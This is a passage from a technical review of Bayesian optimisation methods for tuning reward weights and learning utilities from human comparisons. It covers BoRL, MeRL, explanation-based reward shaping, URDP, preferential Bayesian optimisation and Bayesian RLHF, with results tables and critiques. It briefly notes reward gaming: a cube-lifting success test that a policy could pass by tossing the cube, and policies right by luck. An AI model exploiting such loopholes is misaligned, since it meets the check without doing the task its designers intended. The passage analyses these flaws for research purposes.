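R_θ = (θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

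For programs that answer questions about tables, the eleven features included how many of the question's names and numbers the program used and how many steps it had. The researchers called their Bayesian search over the weights BoRL. Each trial worked as follows:

1. Expected improvement, applied to a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, picks the weights θ.
2. R_θ ranks the successful programs found so far for each question, and training keeps only those ranked highest.
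3. A policy trains on these programs for a fixed number of steps.
4. The policy's accuracy on held-out questions becomes J(θ).

J uses the same flawed test of success as the original reward, but applies it to new questions. This lets it correct the reward without anyone having to label which programs were right by luck. A policy that has learned to look up gold medals when asked about silver will sometimes give the right answer on the training questions, but it will fail more often on tables where the two columns have different leaders.

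The rival method, MeRL, adjusts θ by gradient while the policy trains. At each step it calculates how the policy's next update would change a smooth version of held-out performance, and moves θ in the direction that improves it. The researchers compared the two methods on a small maze game with written directions and on two sets of questions about Wikipedia tables. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

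| | Maze | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 69.8 | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| BoRL | 72.3 | 43.8 | 74.2 |
| MeRL | 74.5 | 44.1 | 74.8 |
| Only correct paths kept (oracle) | 92.6 | – | – |

In the maze, all the policies reached about 100% in training, so the differences come entirely from their performance on new mazes. BoRL closed 11% of the gap to the oracle and MeRL closed 21%. On WikiSQL, BoRL produced no improvement. These gains are small for searches of hundreds or thousands of trials.

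The ranking of the two methods is less certain than it looks in the table. The standard deviation across maze runs was above 2 points for both, so with five runs each, a difference of 2.2 points could be due to chance. MeRL also started from a policy already trained on the original reward. On the 60 mazes used for tuning, MeRL led by 7.7 points, but most of that lead disappeared on the test mazes. Still, MeRL did better on all three tasks.

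BoRL may have struggled partly because of how it parameterised the search. Step 2 uses R_θ only to rank programs, and doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Many settings of θ therefore give the same training data, but a standard kernel represents them as different points. Fixing the overall size of the weights would have removed one dimension from the search without ruling out any ranking.

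A further experiment supports the view itself, because the auxiliary reward's features improved accuracy more when used in training than when used to choose among finished programs. The researchers took policies trained without the auxiliary reward and chose among their finished programs using a learned scoring rule with the same features. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points, or rose by 0.2 if the rule also used the policy's own probabilities. Using the features in training, as MeRL did, raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

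### Spreading one score over many words

A language model in training usually receives its reward as a single number at the end of an answer, which makes it hard to tell which words earned it. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* spreads the reward over the answer using explanation methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to the reward model's score. One of these methods, SHAP, averages the change in score when a word is added to different subsets of the other words. In the paper's toy example, "I like apples" scores 2.1, and SHAP attributes 0.32 to "I", 0.62 to "like" and 1.17 to "apples".

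The method turns these credits into shares that sum to 1, here 21%, 29% and 50%, and combines them with the original reward r:

reward for a word = w₁ × (its share) × r + w₂ × r (last word only), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

If w₁ = 0.8, the three words receive 0.36, 0.48 and 1.26, which still add up to 2.1. The weights change only the timing of the policy's reward, and the researchers argue that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but affects how easily training finds it. Each further explanation signal adds a share and a weight. The study used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of altered answers, and the reward model's attention, which records how strongly the model draws on each word.

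Bayesian optimisation chose the weights over 25 trials. The first five were evenly spread, and a noise-tolerant version of log expected improvement picked the rest. Each trial trained on only 80 examples, and J was the average reward on held-out prompts. The best weights were then used in a full training run.

The next table gives all the results. "Score" is the average reward model score on test prompts. "Win" is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the starting model's, adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 Turbo also marked. The researchers ran every experiment on two datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback (UF), and used MT-Bench for the UltraFeedback models.

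| Method | HH score | HH win | UF score | UF win | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – | 7.20 |
| Reward at the end only | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 | 7.17 |
| Attention, fixed weight | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 | 7.28 |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 | 7.81 |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 | 7.28 |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.8 | 4.37 | 60.8 | 7.37 |
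| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.6 | 4.37 | 56.7 | 7.59 |
| SHAP + attention, tuned | 6.47 | 56.9 | 4.48 | 51.1 | 7.71 |
| LIME + attention, tuned | 6.30 | 54.1 | 4.45 | 55.0 | 7.03 |
| SHAP + LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 | 7.61 |
| All three, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0 | 4.44 | 59.6 | 7.38 |

The evidence that tuning helps is mixed. The combination of SHAP and LIME had the highest score on both datasets and the highest win rate on one, but the cleanest test of tuning is to compare the same signal with a fixed and a tuned weight. For SHAP and LIME, tuning improved six of the ten figures and worsened four. On UltraFeedback it lowered the reward model's score for both, from 4.46 to 4.37, although the search was meant to raise that score. The fixed weight of 0.8 was among the values the search could have selected, so either 25 trials were too few to find it, or the weights that do best over 80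 examples differ from those that do best in a full run.

The results with a third signal suggest the same problem. The search could have given the extra signal a weight of zero, so adding it should never have made the result worse, yet the version with all three signals scored below the plain reward on HH-RLHF. The researchers conclude that the search had not explored enough. They also report no spread over repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

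The trials are also flawed as measurements because each one continued from the best policy so far, to save computation, instead of starting afresh. A setting tried twentieth therefore built on the training from earlier trials and may have scored higher for that reason alone. The surrogate has no input for trial order, so it models the gain as an effect of the weights.

The source of J matters most for this view. The reward model that trained the policy also scored the trials, so the outer level had no independent standard for correcting the inner one. Win rates from a separate judge, GPT-4 Turbo, sometimes conflicted with the reward model's scores. On UltraFeedback, SHAP with attention had the second-highest score but the lowest win rate. Searching against the win rate would have been closer to the spirit of the optimal reward problem, but it would have meant paying for a second judge in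 every trial.

### A language model writes the terms and a search sets their strengths

All the methods so far begin with a fixed list of reward terms. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (URDP) instead uses a language model to choose the terms. In each round, the model writes 16 candidate reward functions for a simulated robot task. The system discards near-duplicates, and Bayesian optimisation tunes the strengths of the terms in each remaining candidate by training policies. The language model then revises the terms based on the training results.

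URDP also gives the search a hint about each term. If a term appears in most of the 16 candidates, the system treats it as familiar, and if it appears in few, as uncertain. A term found in 12 of them gets an uncertainty U of 0.25, and one found in two gets 0.875. The kernel uses these values to stretch the distance between settings:

distance = √( Σ ((θⱼ − θ′ⱼ) / Uⱼ)² )

Changing the familiar term's strength by 0.1 counts as a distance of 0.4, while the same change to the unusual term counts as only 0.11. The surrogate therefore assumes that the score varies quickly with familiar terms and slowly with unusual ones. The acquisition function adds a penalty for moving away from the best setting so far:

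uEI(θ) = EI(θ) × exp( −Σ Uⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ,best)² )

If the strengths run from 0 to 1, changing the familiar term's strength by 0.5 cuts expected improvement by 6%, and changing the unusual term's strength by the same amount cuts it by 20%. The search uses more of its trials on the familiar terms.

U measures how often a language model repeats itself, which is different from what the surrogate's σ measures. The researchers' own results suggest that terms the model rarely writes can still affect training. When they removed the terms with U above 0.9 on a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the policies became clearly worse. Removing a term is the same as setting its strength to zero, so the score depended on the strengths of those terms. The description of the method is also inconsistent, since the text gives uncertain reward functions more tuning trials and the pseudocode gives them fewer.

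The overall results are still strong. The main comparison is with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the reward function and revises both its terms and its numbers after each round. The researchers gave both systems the same number of simulations on 35 tasks. On the Isaac tasks, a score of 0 matches the result of a bare success signal, and 1 matches the result of a reward written by human experts. The other two columns show success rates.

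| | Isaac (9 tasks) | Dexterity (20 tasks) | ManiSkill2 (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward | 1.00 | 0.459 | 0.434 |
| Eureka | 1.61 | 0.466 | 0.449 |
| URDP | 3.42 | 0.675 | 0.792 |

On these averages, URDP outperformed Eureka by 113%, 45% and 76%. The researchers report 132% for Isaac, which does not match their averages. URDP also reached its best results with about half as many training runs, for example 32 instead of 99 on ManiSkill2.

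The researchers replaced parts of the system to find out where the gain came from. When the language model set the strengths along with the terms, results fell on the tasks tested from all three benchmarks. When it set the strengths in a separate step, it still did worse than Bayesian optimisation. Replacing the modified search with a standard one made less difference. On the Isaac tasks, URDP matched or beat the standard version with 80% of the trials. A team could therefore probably get most of the benefit from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, without the special kernel.

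In one detailed example, again with the robot hand, the choice of terms mattered more than their strengths. The language model replaced a reward for distance with one for speed, and the score rose from 0.93 to 1.58. Tuning the strengths, which cannot add a missing term, then raised the score to about 1.88.

URDP had an advantage over the language-model study because a simulator can measure success directly. In the chair-pushing task, for instance, success means that the chair is within 0.3 of its target and has not tilted too far. But some of these tests omit part of the task. The description of the cube-lifting task specifies a stable grasp and accurate vertical movement, but the test checks only whether the cube is higher than 0.2, so a policy that tossed the cube into the air would pass.

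### Other ways to set the weights

Gradient methods such as MeRL are the strongest alternative to Bayesian optimisation where they apply. Agarwal and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation searches globally and is easier to implement, but on their tasks these advantages did not make up for the lack of gradients. A full trial can also measure a weight's long-term effect, whereas MeRL considers only its effect on the policy's next update. If a penalty makes the office assistant less useful at first but more useful after a thousand updates, when it has learned to save its questions for a good moment, a one-step gradient will tend to reduce the penalty before that benefit appears.

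A language model can also choose the weights itself, without a surrogate. URDP's experiments show how this can fail. On the robot-hand task, Eureka kept the same two terms for four rounds and changed only their numbers. The sensitivity to orientation was 5, 10, 10 and then 50, and the scores were 1.05, 0.90, 1.02 and 0.96, so the changes seem unsystematic. However, the experiments used a December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the gap may no longer be as large. The two approaches are also easy to combine. Stenger and colleagues describe systems in which a language model suggests starting points or supplies background knowledge and a surrogate keeps track of the results, though they say such systems still need thorough testing on real machines.

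Other methods change the balance between several rewards while the policy trains. Suppose the office assistant learns from separate rewards for finishing tasks, being polite and not intruding. Once all its answers are equally polite, the politeness reward no longer favours one over another. A rule can immediately move weight to the rewards that still vary, or to those where progress has stalled, whereas a fixed θ has to be a compromise between what helps early in training and what helps late.

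MeRL tunes its reward weights with gradients and keeps changing them during training, while BoRL uses Bayesian optimisation and has to hold them fixed within a trial. Comparing the two methods therefore cannot show whether gradients or adaptation produced MeRL's lead.

Reweighting during training takes about one run instead of dozens, which may be reason enough to choose it for a large model. But the final policy depends on the whole sequence of weights, so there is no single reward function to inspect or reuse. Someone also has to choose the reweighting rule's own settings, such as how fast the weights may move, perhaps by running trials. The rule can also respond only to signals available during training, which excludes outcomes such as whether users still trust the assistant a month later.

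### When a fixed setting is worth its trials

Stenger and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation over other gradient-free methods when each test is expensive and noisy. Their own small benchmark suggests how large the gain might be. They tuned four parameters of a simulated controller in runs of 40 trials, with 20 runs per method. The median final cost was 4,647 with evenly spread settings and 4,310 with Bayesian optimisation using log expected improvement, a 7% reduction. The difference was statistically significant, but before building a complicated system, a team would want to know whether a 7% improvement justifies the work.

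Elapsed time can matter as much as computation. Evenly spread settings can all be tested at once, while standard Bayesian optimisation uses each result to choose the next setting. If each language-model run takes 60 hours, 40 trials take 100 days in sequence, or two and a half days in parallel if enough processors are free. Testing settings in batches, as BoRL did, is a reasonable compromise.

The number of parameters probably explains much of why some attempts succeeded and others disappointed. Marco and colleagues cut their cost by a third with 25 short experiments on two weights, whereas BoRL ran 2,064 trials on 18 weights and gained 2.5 points of accuracy. A team that can run only 50 trials should tune the few weights it has most reason to doubt and hold the rest constant.

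A search is also worth less if its result soon stops being valid. Doubling the length of the pole reversed which of the two weights should be large, so weights tuned for the shorter pole would have been a poor guide for the longer one. A penalty tuned for one language model may likewise fail on its successor. A company that retrains every few months has to budget for repeating the search, or check that a search on a small model, which takes less compute, finds the same weights as a search on a large one.

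For the office assistant, the method is easiest to justify if the company trusts a measured outcome more than any formula for the reward. It could count how many users switch the assistant off within a month. This count would reflect interruptions, prying into private files and unfinished tasks, weighted roughly by how much users care about each. But each trial would then last a month, and the company would have replaced the model well before it finished twenty trials in sequence. It could test different versions on different groups of users at the same time, but some of those users would get a version whose reward included no penalty.

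## The view that people's comparisons should supply the objective

The company could show people two versions of the assistant and ask which they would rather keep, instead of waiting a month to count how many users switch it off. According to the second of the four views, answers like these should supply the objective. Nobody has a formula for tact or comfort, but most people can say which of two examples they prefer. A search should therefore infer a value function from people's answers and ask the questions that will be most informative.

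The surrogate then models a utility u, inferred from people's choices, instead of a score J returned by each trial. Supporters regard u as closer to the intended value V than any fixed metric, although it can reflect only what those people notice.

People can judge either whole policies or single outcomes, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. If they compare policies trained with different reward parameters, u is a function of θ, and each question may need a new training run. If they judge single outcomes, such as one grasp or one answer, u is a function of the outcome and can serve as the reward itself. Judging outcomes usually takes more questions, but each one requires little besides a person's attention.

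### Ratings, and when to ask for one

The simplest kind of answer is a number. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues taught a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a weighted cardboard box, using an expert's ratings between −1000 and 1000. They fitted a Gaussian process to the ratings as a function of the forces at the fingertips. Its mean supplied the reward for every attempt, so the expert had to rate only a few. After each round of 15 attempts, the system decided whether to ask:

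1. An acquisition function picks the most promising outcome among those the robot has produced so far.
2. If the expert has already rated that outcome, the round ends without a question.
3. Otherwise the system compares the surrogate's uncertainty about the outcome, σ, with the typical noise in the expert's ratings, s. If σ/s is above a threshold λ, the robot repeats the attempt and the expert rates it.
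4. The surrogate is refitted, and the steps repeat until one of them ends the round.

The threshold stops the system from asking about differences smaller than the expert's inconsistency. In simulation, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions but moderately reduced performance, while much larger values stopped the robot from learning the task.

The real hand learned a good grasp in all three trials of 150 attempts each, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the trial that needed 27, a thumb joint broke partway through. The robot could no longer reproduce its good grasps, and its new attempts produced unfamiliar forces. This raised the uncertainty and triggered more requests for ratings until the robot learned another way to hold the box. With a hand-written reward for total finger force, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it level. The reward learned in the first trial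 also worked for a wooden pestle, with no new ratings.

Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings to comparisons because a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information. They cite a review in which the psychologist George Miller put people's capacity at 1.6 to 3.9 bits per judgement for stimuli that vary in one dimension. People can also express a strong preference through a rating, but not through a single choice.

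The weakness of ratings is that people's scales drift. An expert who gives 800 to the first decent grasp has little room left to score a much better one. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people are poor at absolute judgements and tend to judge relative to what is in front of them. Most later work uses comparisons because they need no scale.

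### From choices to utilities

Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani published the standard model in 2005. Eric Brochu applied interactive Bayesian optimisation to graphics and animation in a 2010 thesis. In 2017, Javier González and colleagues published a rule for choosing the pairs to compare. Their paper's title, *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, is now the usual name for the method.

The model gives u a Gaussian process prior with mean zero, as if it were an ordinary score. It then assumes that a judge who compares A and B perceives each utility with some random error, of standard deviation s, and picks whichever seems higher. The difference between two such errors has variance 2s², so

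P(A preferred to B) = Φ(z), where z = (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 s)

This is the probit likelihood, which resembles the Bradley-Terry formula but uses the normal curve in place of the logistic one. If two options have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their utilities differ by √2 s, the option with higher utility has an 84% chance.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of every answer received. When the data are scores with normal noise, this product gives another normal distribution, which is why the earlier formulas for μ and σ were exact. Each comparison instead multiplies the prior by an S-shaped curve, so the result is lopsided. Turning it into a proper distribution requires an integral over the utilities of all the compared settings at once, which in general has no simple formula.

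The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the lopsided posterior with a normal distribution that matches it at its peak. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) set out the steps in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. Here, **u** is the list of utilities at the settings compared so far, and K is the table of kernel values for those settings.

1. Find the peak. This is the list û that minimises −Σ log Φ(zᵢ) + ½ **u**ᵀK⁻¹**u**. The first term penalises utilities that make the observed choices unlikely, and the second penalises utilities that the prior considers implausible. The sum has a single minimum, so a standard solver finds it quickly.
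2. Measure how sharply the posterior curves at the peak. The prior contributes K⁻¹ and the comparisons contribute a matrix C.
3. Use a normal distribution with mean û and covariance (K⁻¹ + C)⁻¹.
4. Predict the utility at a new setting θ, with mean **k**ᵀK⁻¹û and variance k(θ, θ) − **k**ᵀ(K + C⁻¹)⁻¹**k**. In practice, software adds a small constant to C so that it can be inverted.

The variance formula has the same form as the one for scores, with C⁻¹ in place of the noise term s²I. But C depends on û, and therefore on which option won each comparison, so σ depends on the answers, unlike with scores. To calculate how much a question would reduce uncertainty, a program therefore has to consider each possible answer separately.

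### One comparison between two assistants

Suppose the company has no data yet and shows a user two assistants, one trained with w = 0.2 and one with w = 0.8. The kernel is unchanged, so the two utilities again have a correlation of 0.135. We use units in which √2 s = 1. The user prefers the first assistant.

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for how one comparison changes the average utility at any setting θ, when the distribution beforehand is normal:

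change in μ(θ) = (φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) × Cov[u(θ), D] / √(Var[D] + 1)

D is the winner's utility minus the loser's, and τ is the mean of D divided by √(Var[D] + 1). Before any data, D has mean zero, so τ = 0 and φ(τ)/Φ(τ) = 0.80. The variance of D is 2 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73, and its covariance with the winner's utility is 1 − 0.135 = 0.865. The winner's utility therefore rises by 0.80 × 0.865 / 1.65 = 0.42, and the loser's falls by 0.42.

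The estimate also changes at other settings. It rises by 0.37 at w = 0 and by 0.19 at w = 0.4, and stays the same at w = 0.5, halfway between the winner and the loser. It now peaks at an untried setting, near w = 0.14, because that setting is close to the winner and further from the loser.

The Laplace approximation gives changes of 0.35 instead of 0.42 because it uses the peak of the posterior, which differs from the average when the distribution is skewed. Menn and colleagues show that the same discrepancy also affects the predicted slope and curvature of u, which matters for methods that use them to choose their next step.

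One choice leaves a lot of uncertainty. The standard deviation at w = 0.2 falls only from 1 to 0.91, and it would still be 0.85 if the user never made mistakes. In the earlier example, a single numerical score with little noise reduced it to 0.10.

The more surprising an answer is, the more it moves the estimates. If the surrogate gave one assistant an 84% chance of winning (τ = 1), a win for that assistant has a multiplier of 0.29 and a win for the other has a multiplier of 1.53, so the surprising answer moves the estimates more than five times as far.

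### Choosing which pair to show

Each answer gives little information, so the choice of pair matters. A good pair includes settings that might be the best, and its outcome is hard to predict.

Dueling Thompson sampling, which González and colleagues introduced, chooses the first option by ordinary Thompson sampling, whose random draw keeps the search from always picking the same option first. It then chooses a second option whose chance of beating the first is especially uncertain.

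A newer rule, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO), picks the pair with the highest value of

EUBO(A, B) = average of max(u(A), u(B))

EUBO is the average utility the company would get if it stopped after this question and deployed the assistant the user preferred, assuming the user's answer were always right. Before any data is collected, the pair w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 has a value of 0.52, while w = 0.2 and w = 0.3 has a value of 0.13, because choosing between two nearly identical assistants gains little. qEUBO extends the rule to the best of q options.

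The knowledge gradient can also be used to choose pairs. Because a comparison has only two possible results, Wu and Gardner's formula gives the average rise in the highest predicted utility exactly, without the simulations that numerical scores require. This look-ahead calculation still starts from an approximate posterior.

They tested the rules on six artificial functions with two to seven parameters, using 100 comparisons after an initial batch and 20 repetitions. A simulated judge made mistakes in either 10% or 30% of comparisons between settings in the top 1%. The knowledge gradient did best on all but one function at the lower error rate, and it beat nearly all the other rules at the higher one. Surprisingly, log expected improvement, which was not designed for comparisons, was competitive with both specialised rules. These results are experimental, and they proved nothing about which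 rule finds the best setting fastest.

EUBO and the knowledge gradient pick the same pairs when answers are free of error. When answers contain errors, EUBO tends to choose two settings close together near the predicted best, where a real judge would often be guessing, while the knowledge gradient chooses settings further apart, on either side of it. On one function with an error-free judge, EUBO ended slightly closer to the optimum (a gap of 0.0182 against 0.0191) because the knowledge gradient allowed for errors the judge did not make. A team should therefore estimate how consistent its judges are before choosing between the two rules.

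When each option is a trained policy, the choice of which options to compare has a larger effect on cost. Comparing two new options requires two training runs per answer, while comparing one new option with the best so far requires only one, as long as the company keeps the earlier policy or a record of what it did.

### Tests on robots and people

Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, found in simulations that comparing a new setting with the best so far gave slightly better results than comparing two new settings. Comparing a new setting with the most recent one was worse.

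Their main aim was to let people reject an option outright. A user can mark a trial as a crash, either because the machine failed or because its behaviour was unacceptable. The program then adds artificial comparisons in which every acceptable trial beats every crashed one. With ten acceptable trials and three crashes, three clicks add 30 comparisons. These capture some of the strength of preference that a plain choice leaves out, which would be useful for rejecting a trial in which an assistant opened a private file.

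On artificial functions where about half the settings counted as crashes, this reduced the share of crashed trials from 30% to 11% when each new setting was compared with the best so far, and from 18% to 12% when both settings were new. The method doesn't guarantee safety, since the search has to crash in a region before it can learn to avoid it.

The researchers also tuned three real machines. On a pendulum that has to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 trials failed with crash feedback, 8 failed with ordinary comparisons and 9 failed with random settings. With a weight added, the counts were 6, 8 and 12. Each count comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance, but the three methods ranked in the same order both times.

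*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the method can work with real people. The study used a motorised hip brace that helps the wearer walk, with six numbers setting the timing and strength of its push. Five healthy adults, all familiar with the device, walked on a treadmill at three speeds. At each speed they compared 20 pairs of settings, which took about 20 minutes including the final checks. The program chose each pair by using the upper confidence bound twice, with a larger κ for one option and a smaller κ for the other.

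The wearers then compared the tuned setting with random ones, without being told that the tuning had ended. They chose the tuned setting 90.7% of the time. This shows that 20 answers were enough to find a good setting, but comparison with random settings is a weak test, because a setting better than only nine in ten of them would also be chosen about 90% of the time.

Physical measurements support the wearers' choices. With the tuned settings, people used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than with the brace switched off. They used 8.6% to 13.0% less than with no brace, which is a fairer comparison for someone deciding whether to wear it. Only two or three of the participants took part in these tests. Still, nobody had set up the program to reduce energy use, so the result is some evidence that comfort and lower effort go together here.

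Optimisation is harder with many parameters. In their local-search study, Menn and colleagues adapted methods that stay near the best setting so far. One, TuRPBO, searches within a region that grows after wins and shrinks after losses. The others estimate the slope of u near the current setting and move uphill. On artificial functions with 8 to 96 parameters, the local methods did best when the function had many parameters and the utility changed quickly. On smooth functions, methods that searched the whole range often did better.

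They also tuned the controllers of two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 parameters. TuRPBO produced the best final controllers, but it started from the best of 165 random trials for the first robot and 510 for the second, then used ten comparisons per parameter. A program made all the comparisons in this study. A person taking 30 seconds for each would need about eight and a half hours to make the 1,020 comparisons for the second robot. Without a good starting point, the purely local methods were less reliable. For most reward functions, it would be easier to ask people about fewer weights.

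### Bayesian RLHF

Judging whole policies is too slow to teach a language model what a good answer looks like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare single answers instead, and the main burden is the number of comparisons they must make. The answers are usually picked at random. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tried to choose them more carefully in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*.

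A Gaussian process over whole texts would be awkward, so the method keeps the neural reward model and adds an estimate of its uncertainty. This estimate again uses the Laplace approximation, now applied to the network's weights. Training finds the weights with the lowest loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well, and if it hardly rises, many values would fit about as well. The matrix of the loss's second derivatives, H, measures this steepness, and the approximate posterior is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights with covariance H⁻¹.

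For a network with 70 million weights, H would have about 5 million billion entries. Cercola and colleagues therefore calculate it only for the last layer, which has about 512 weights, so H has about 262,000 entries. The rest of the network computes a list of features **h** from the answer, and the last layer turns **h** into a score. The variance of the score is **h**ᵀH⁻¹**h**, which is high for an answer with features unlike those in the training comparisons.

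To pick a pair, the program draws a random score for each candidate answer from this posterior and takes the answer with the highest draw. It then scores every possible rival:

rival score = α × (strength) + (1 − α) × (uncertainty)

Strength measures how likely the rival is to win, and uncertainty is the variance of its predicted chance of winning against the first answer. The program rescales both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 so that neither dominates because of its units. With α = 1 it compares strong answers with each other, and with α = 0 it picks the rival with the highest uncertainty.

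The researchers first compared their method with preferential Bayesian optimisation on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long, curved valley. With two parameters, their method ended with 44% less error on average. With ten parameters, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural version completed all 4,000. The researchers attribute such failures to how Gaussian processes scale.

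The memory failure at ten parameters probably came from the particular implementation rather than from scaling. The 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 settings, so the kernel matrix has at most 1.7 million entries and takes up about 14 megabytes, and the machine had 13 gigabytes. Menn and colleagues ran EUBO with a Gaussian process on a function of 64 parameters for 640 comparisons in about 82 minutes. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so a Gaussian process would eventually become impractical, but a search over ten reward weights is unlikely to need that many comparisons.

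The language test used Pythia-70M, a small open model, and a public collection of prompts for helpful and harmless dialogue. The policy generated candidate answers, and another reward model, PairRM, was used in place of a human judge. The table shows how often the trained reward model agreed with PairRM on new prompts, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | 1,400 comparisons (average of 3 runs) | 3,500 comparisons (1 run) |
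|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.561 | 0.549 |
| α = 0 | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.577 | 0.615 |
| α = 1 | 0.593 | 0.635 |

Every version with chosen pairs did better than random pairs, which is encouraging. The best improvement with 1,400 comparisons was 3.6 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs was 2.2 points for random pairs and 1.4 for α = 0.5. The results are weak evidence about the mixed rule itself, because α = 0, 0.5 and 1 were within half a point of each other. With 3,500 comparisons, the gap between the best version and random pairs grew to 8.6 points. But this was a single run, and the accuracy with random pairs was lower than with 1,400, so these figures may be very noisy.

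The uncertainty estimate also covers only about 512 of the roughly 6 million weights in the last two layers, all of which the researchers retrained. Whether such estimates are accurate in large reward models is a separate problem.

More importantly, Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human judgments and did not evaluate a policy trained on the improved reward model. Their result supports the claim that choosing which pairs to compare can reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting assistant. They also note that the original 2017 work on RLHF chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and that on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

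### When people contradict themselves

All these methods assume that a person has a fixed utility for each option and reports it with random errors. People often don't judge that way. Someone may prefer assistant A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is more polite, and C to A because it asks before opening files. No set of utilities can reproduce this cycle. If the data contain one comparison of each pair and the three settings are equally correlated, the model gives all three the same utility and treats the pattern as error.

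Supporters can reply that this is a reasonable summary if the three are about equally good overall, and that more answers will average out real mistakes. Wu and Gardner's tests with 30% errors support the second point, but the simulated mistakes were independent. A tired judge who starts picking the left-hand option makes the same mistake repeatedly, and averaging won't remove it, which is one reason to keep sessions short. Liu and colleagues gave their participants a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking.

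People may also have no preference, or not know what they prefer. "Equally good" is evidence that two utilities are close, whereas "I don't know" may not be evidence about either. Liu and colleagues recorded a tie as two opposite votes, and say that this leaves the average estimate unchanged while reducing uncertainty. The average stays unchanged only if the model already rated the two options equally. Otherwise the votes pull the two estimates together, as a tie should. Ou and colleagues discarded both kinds of answer in their ranking interfaces because their optimiser could not model them.

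The form of the question affects how much information people can give. Ou and colleagues (written 2022, published 2026) ran an online study with 360 participants and six interfaces. Participants tuned either a news summariser or a program that adjusted the colours of photographs. Some rated one result at a time, some compared two, and others rated or ranked a longer list. People who rated single results needed more rounds than people who compared pairs. Ranking a list took longer per round than comparing a pair, but no longer per item, and a ranking of five options contains ten pairwise comparisons.

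The researchers recommend a ranking in which people can also leave gaps to show how much better one option is than another. This would combine the advantages of ratings and comparisons, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. They report that it produced higher learned utility than every other interface, but their table shows no significant difference from the other two ranking interfaces for text summaries. They also used different optimisers for ratings and rankings, so the differences in results between the two don't isolate the effect of the interface.

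### When aims change or people disagree

A person's aims may change during the session. Someone who has never used an office assistant may welcome frequent questions at first and resent them by the tenth task. The standard model treats the earlier and later answers as conflicting evidence about one fixed utility, so its estimate falls somewhere between them.

One remedy is to add the time of each answer to the surrogate's inputs, so that older answers count for less. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 20 questions, utilities 20 questions apart would have a correlation of 0.61. However, the model then gives less weight to all older answers, including those that are still useful, so it needs more answers. An easier check is to repeat an early question near the end. If many people reverse their choice, first impressions are a poor guide, and the company may want to rely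 on judgements made after a week of use.

Disagreement between people is harder to treat as error. Menn and colleagues asked three members of their laboratory to tune a small drone's backflip, each starting from the same settings and using 15 trials. One ended with a small flip, another with a round one and the third with a fast one. A model that pooled their answers might have produced a flip that none of them wanted.

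When each person has their own machine, the simplest solution is to fit a separate model for each, as in the drone and exoskeleton studies. This wastes whatever people have in common. A standard statistical alternative splits each person's utility into a shared part and a personal part:

u_person(θ) = shared(θ) + personal(θ)

Each part gets its own Gaussian process. If the two parts have equal variance and the same kernel, the single comparison in the earlier example still raises that user's utility for w = 0.2 by 0.42, and it raises everyone else's by 0.21. Estimates for a new user then start from other people's comparisons, so the new user has fewer questions to answer. The relative size of the two parts can be estimated from the data, which can also show how much people disagree.

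The model does not determine which policy to choose when everyone has to share one. Adding up users' utilities requires a common scale, which comparisons cannot supply because, as Wu and Gardner note, the size of the judge's error cannot be separated from the scale of the utility. Suppose one user picks the quieter assistant 95% of the time and another picks the more talkative one 60% of the time. If the model assumes the same error for both, the first user's preference counts as 1.64 units and the second's as 0.25, so the sum favours the quiet assistant. That weighting is right if people answer more consistently because they care more, but wrong if the second user cares just as much and was distracted.

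The company could instead give each person one vote, in which case these two users would tie, or choose the policy that is best for the least satisfied user. It could not learn which rule to use from more comparisons of the same kind, so it has to choose one itself, much as Marco and colleagues had to choose the performance weights for their robot arm.

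## The view that the aim is to find every reward consistent with the evidence

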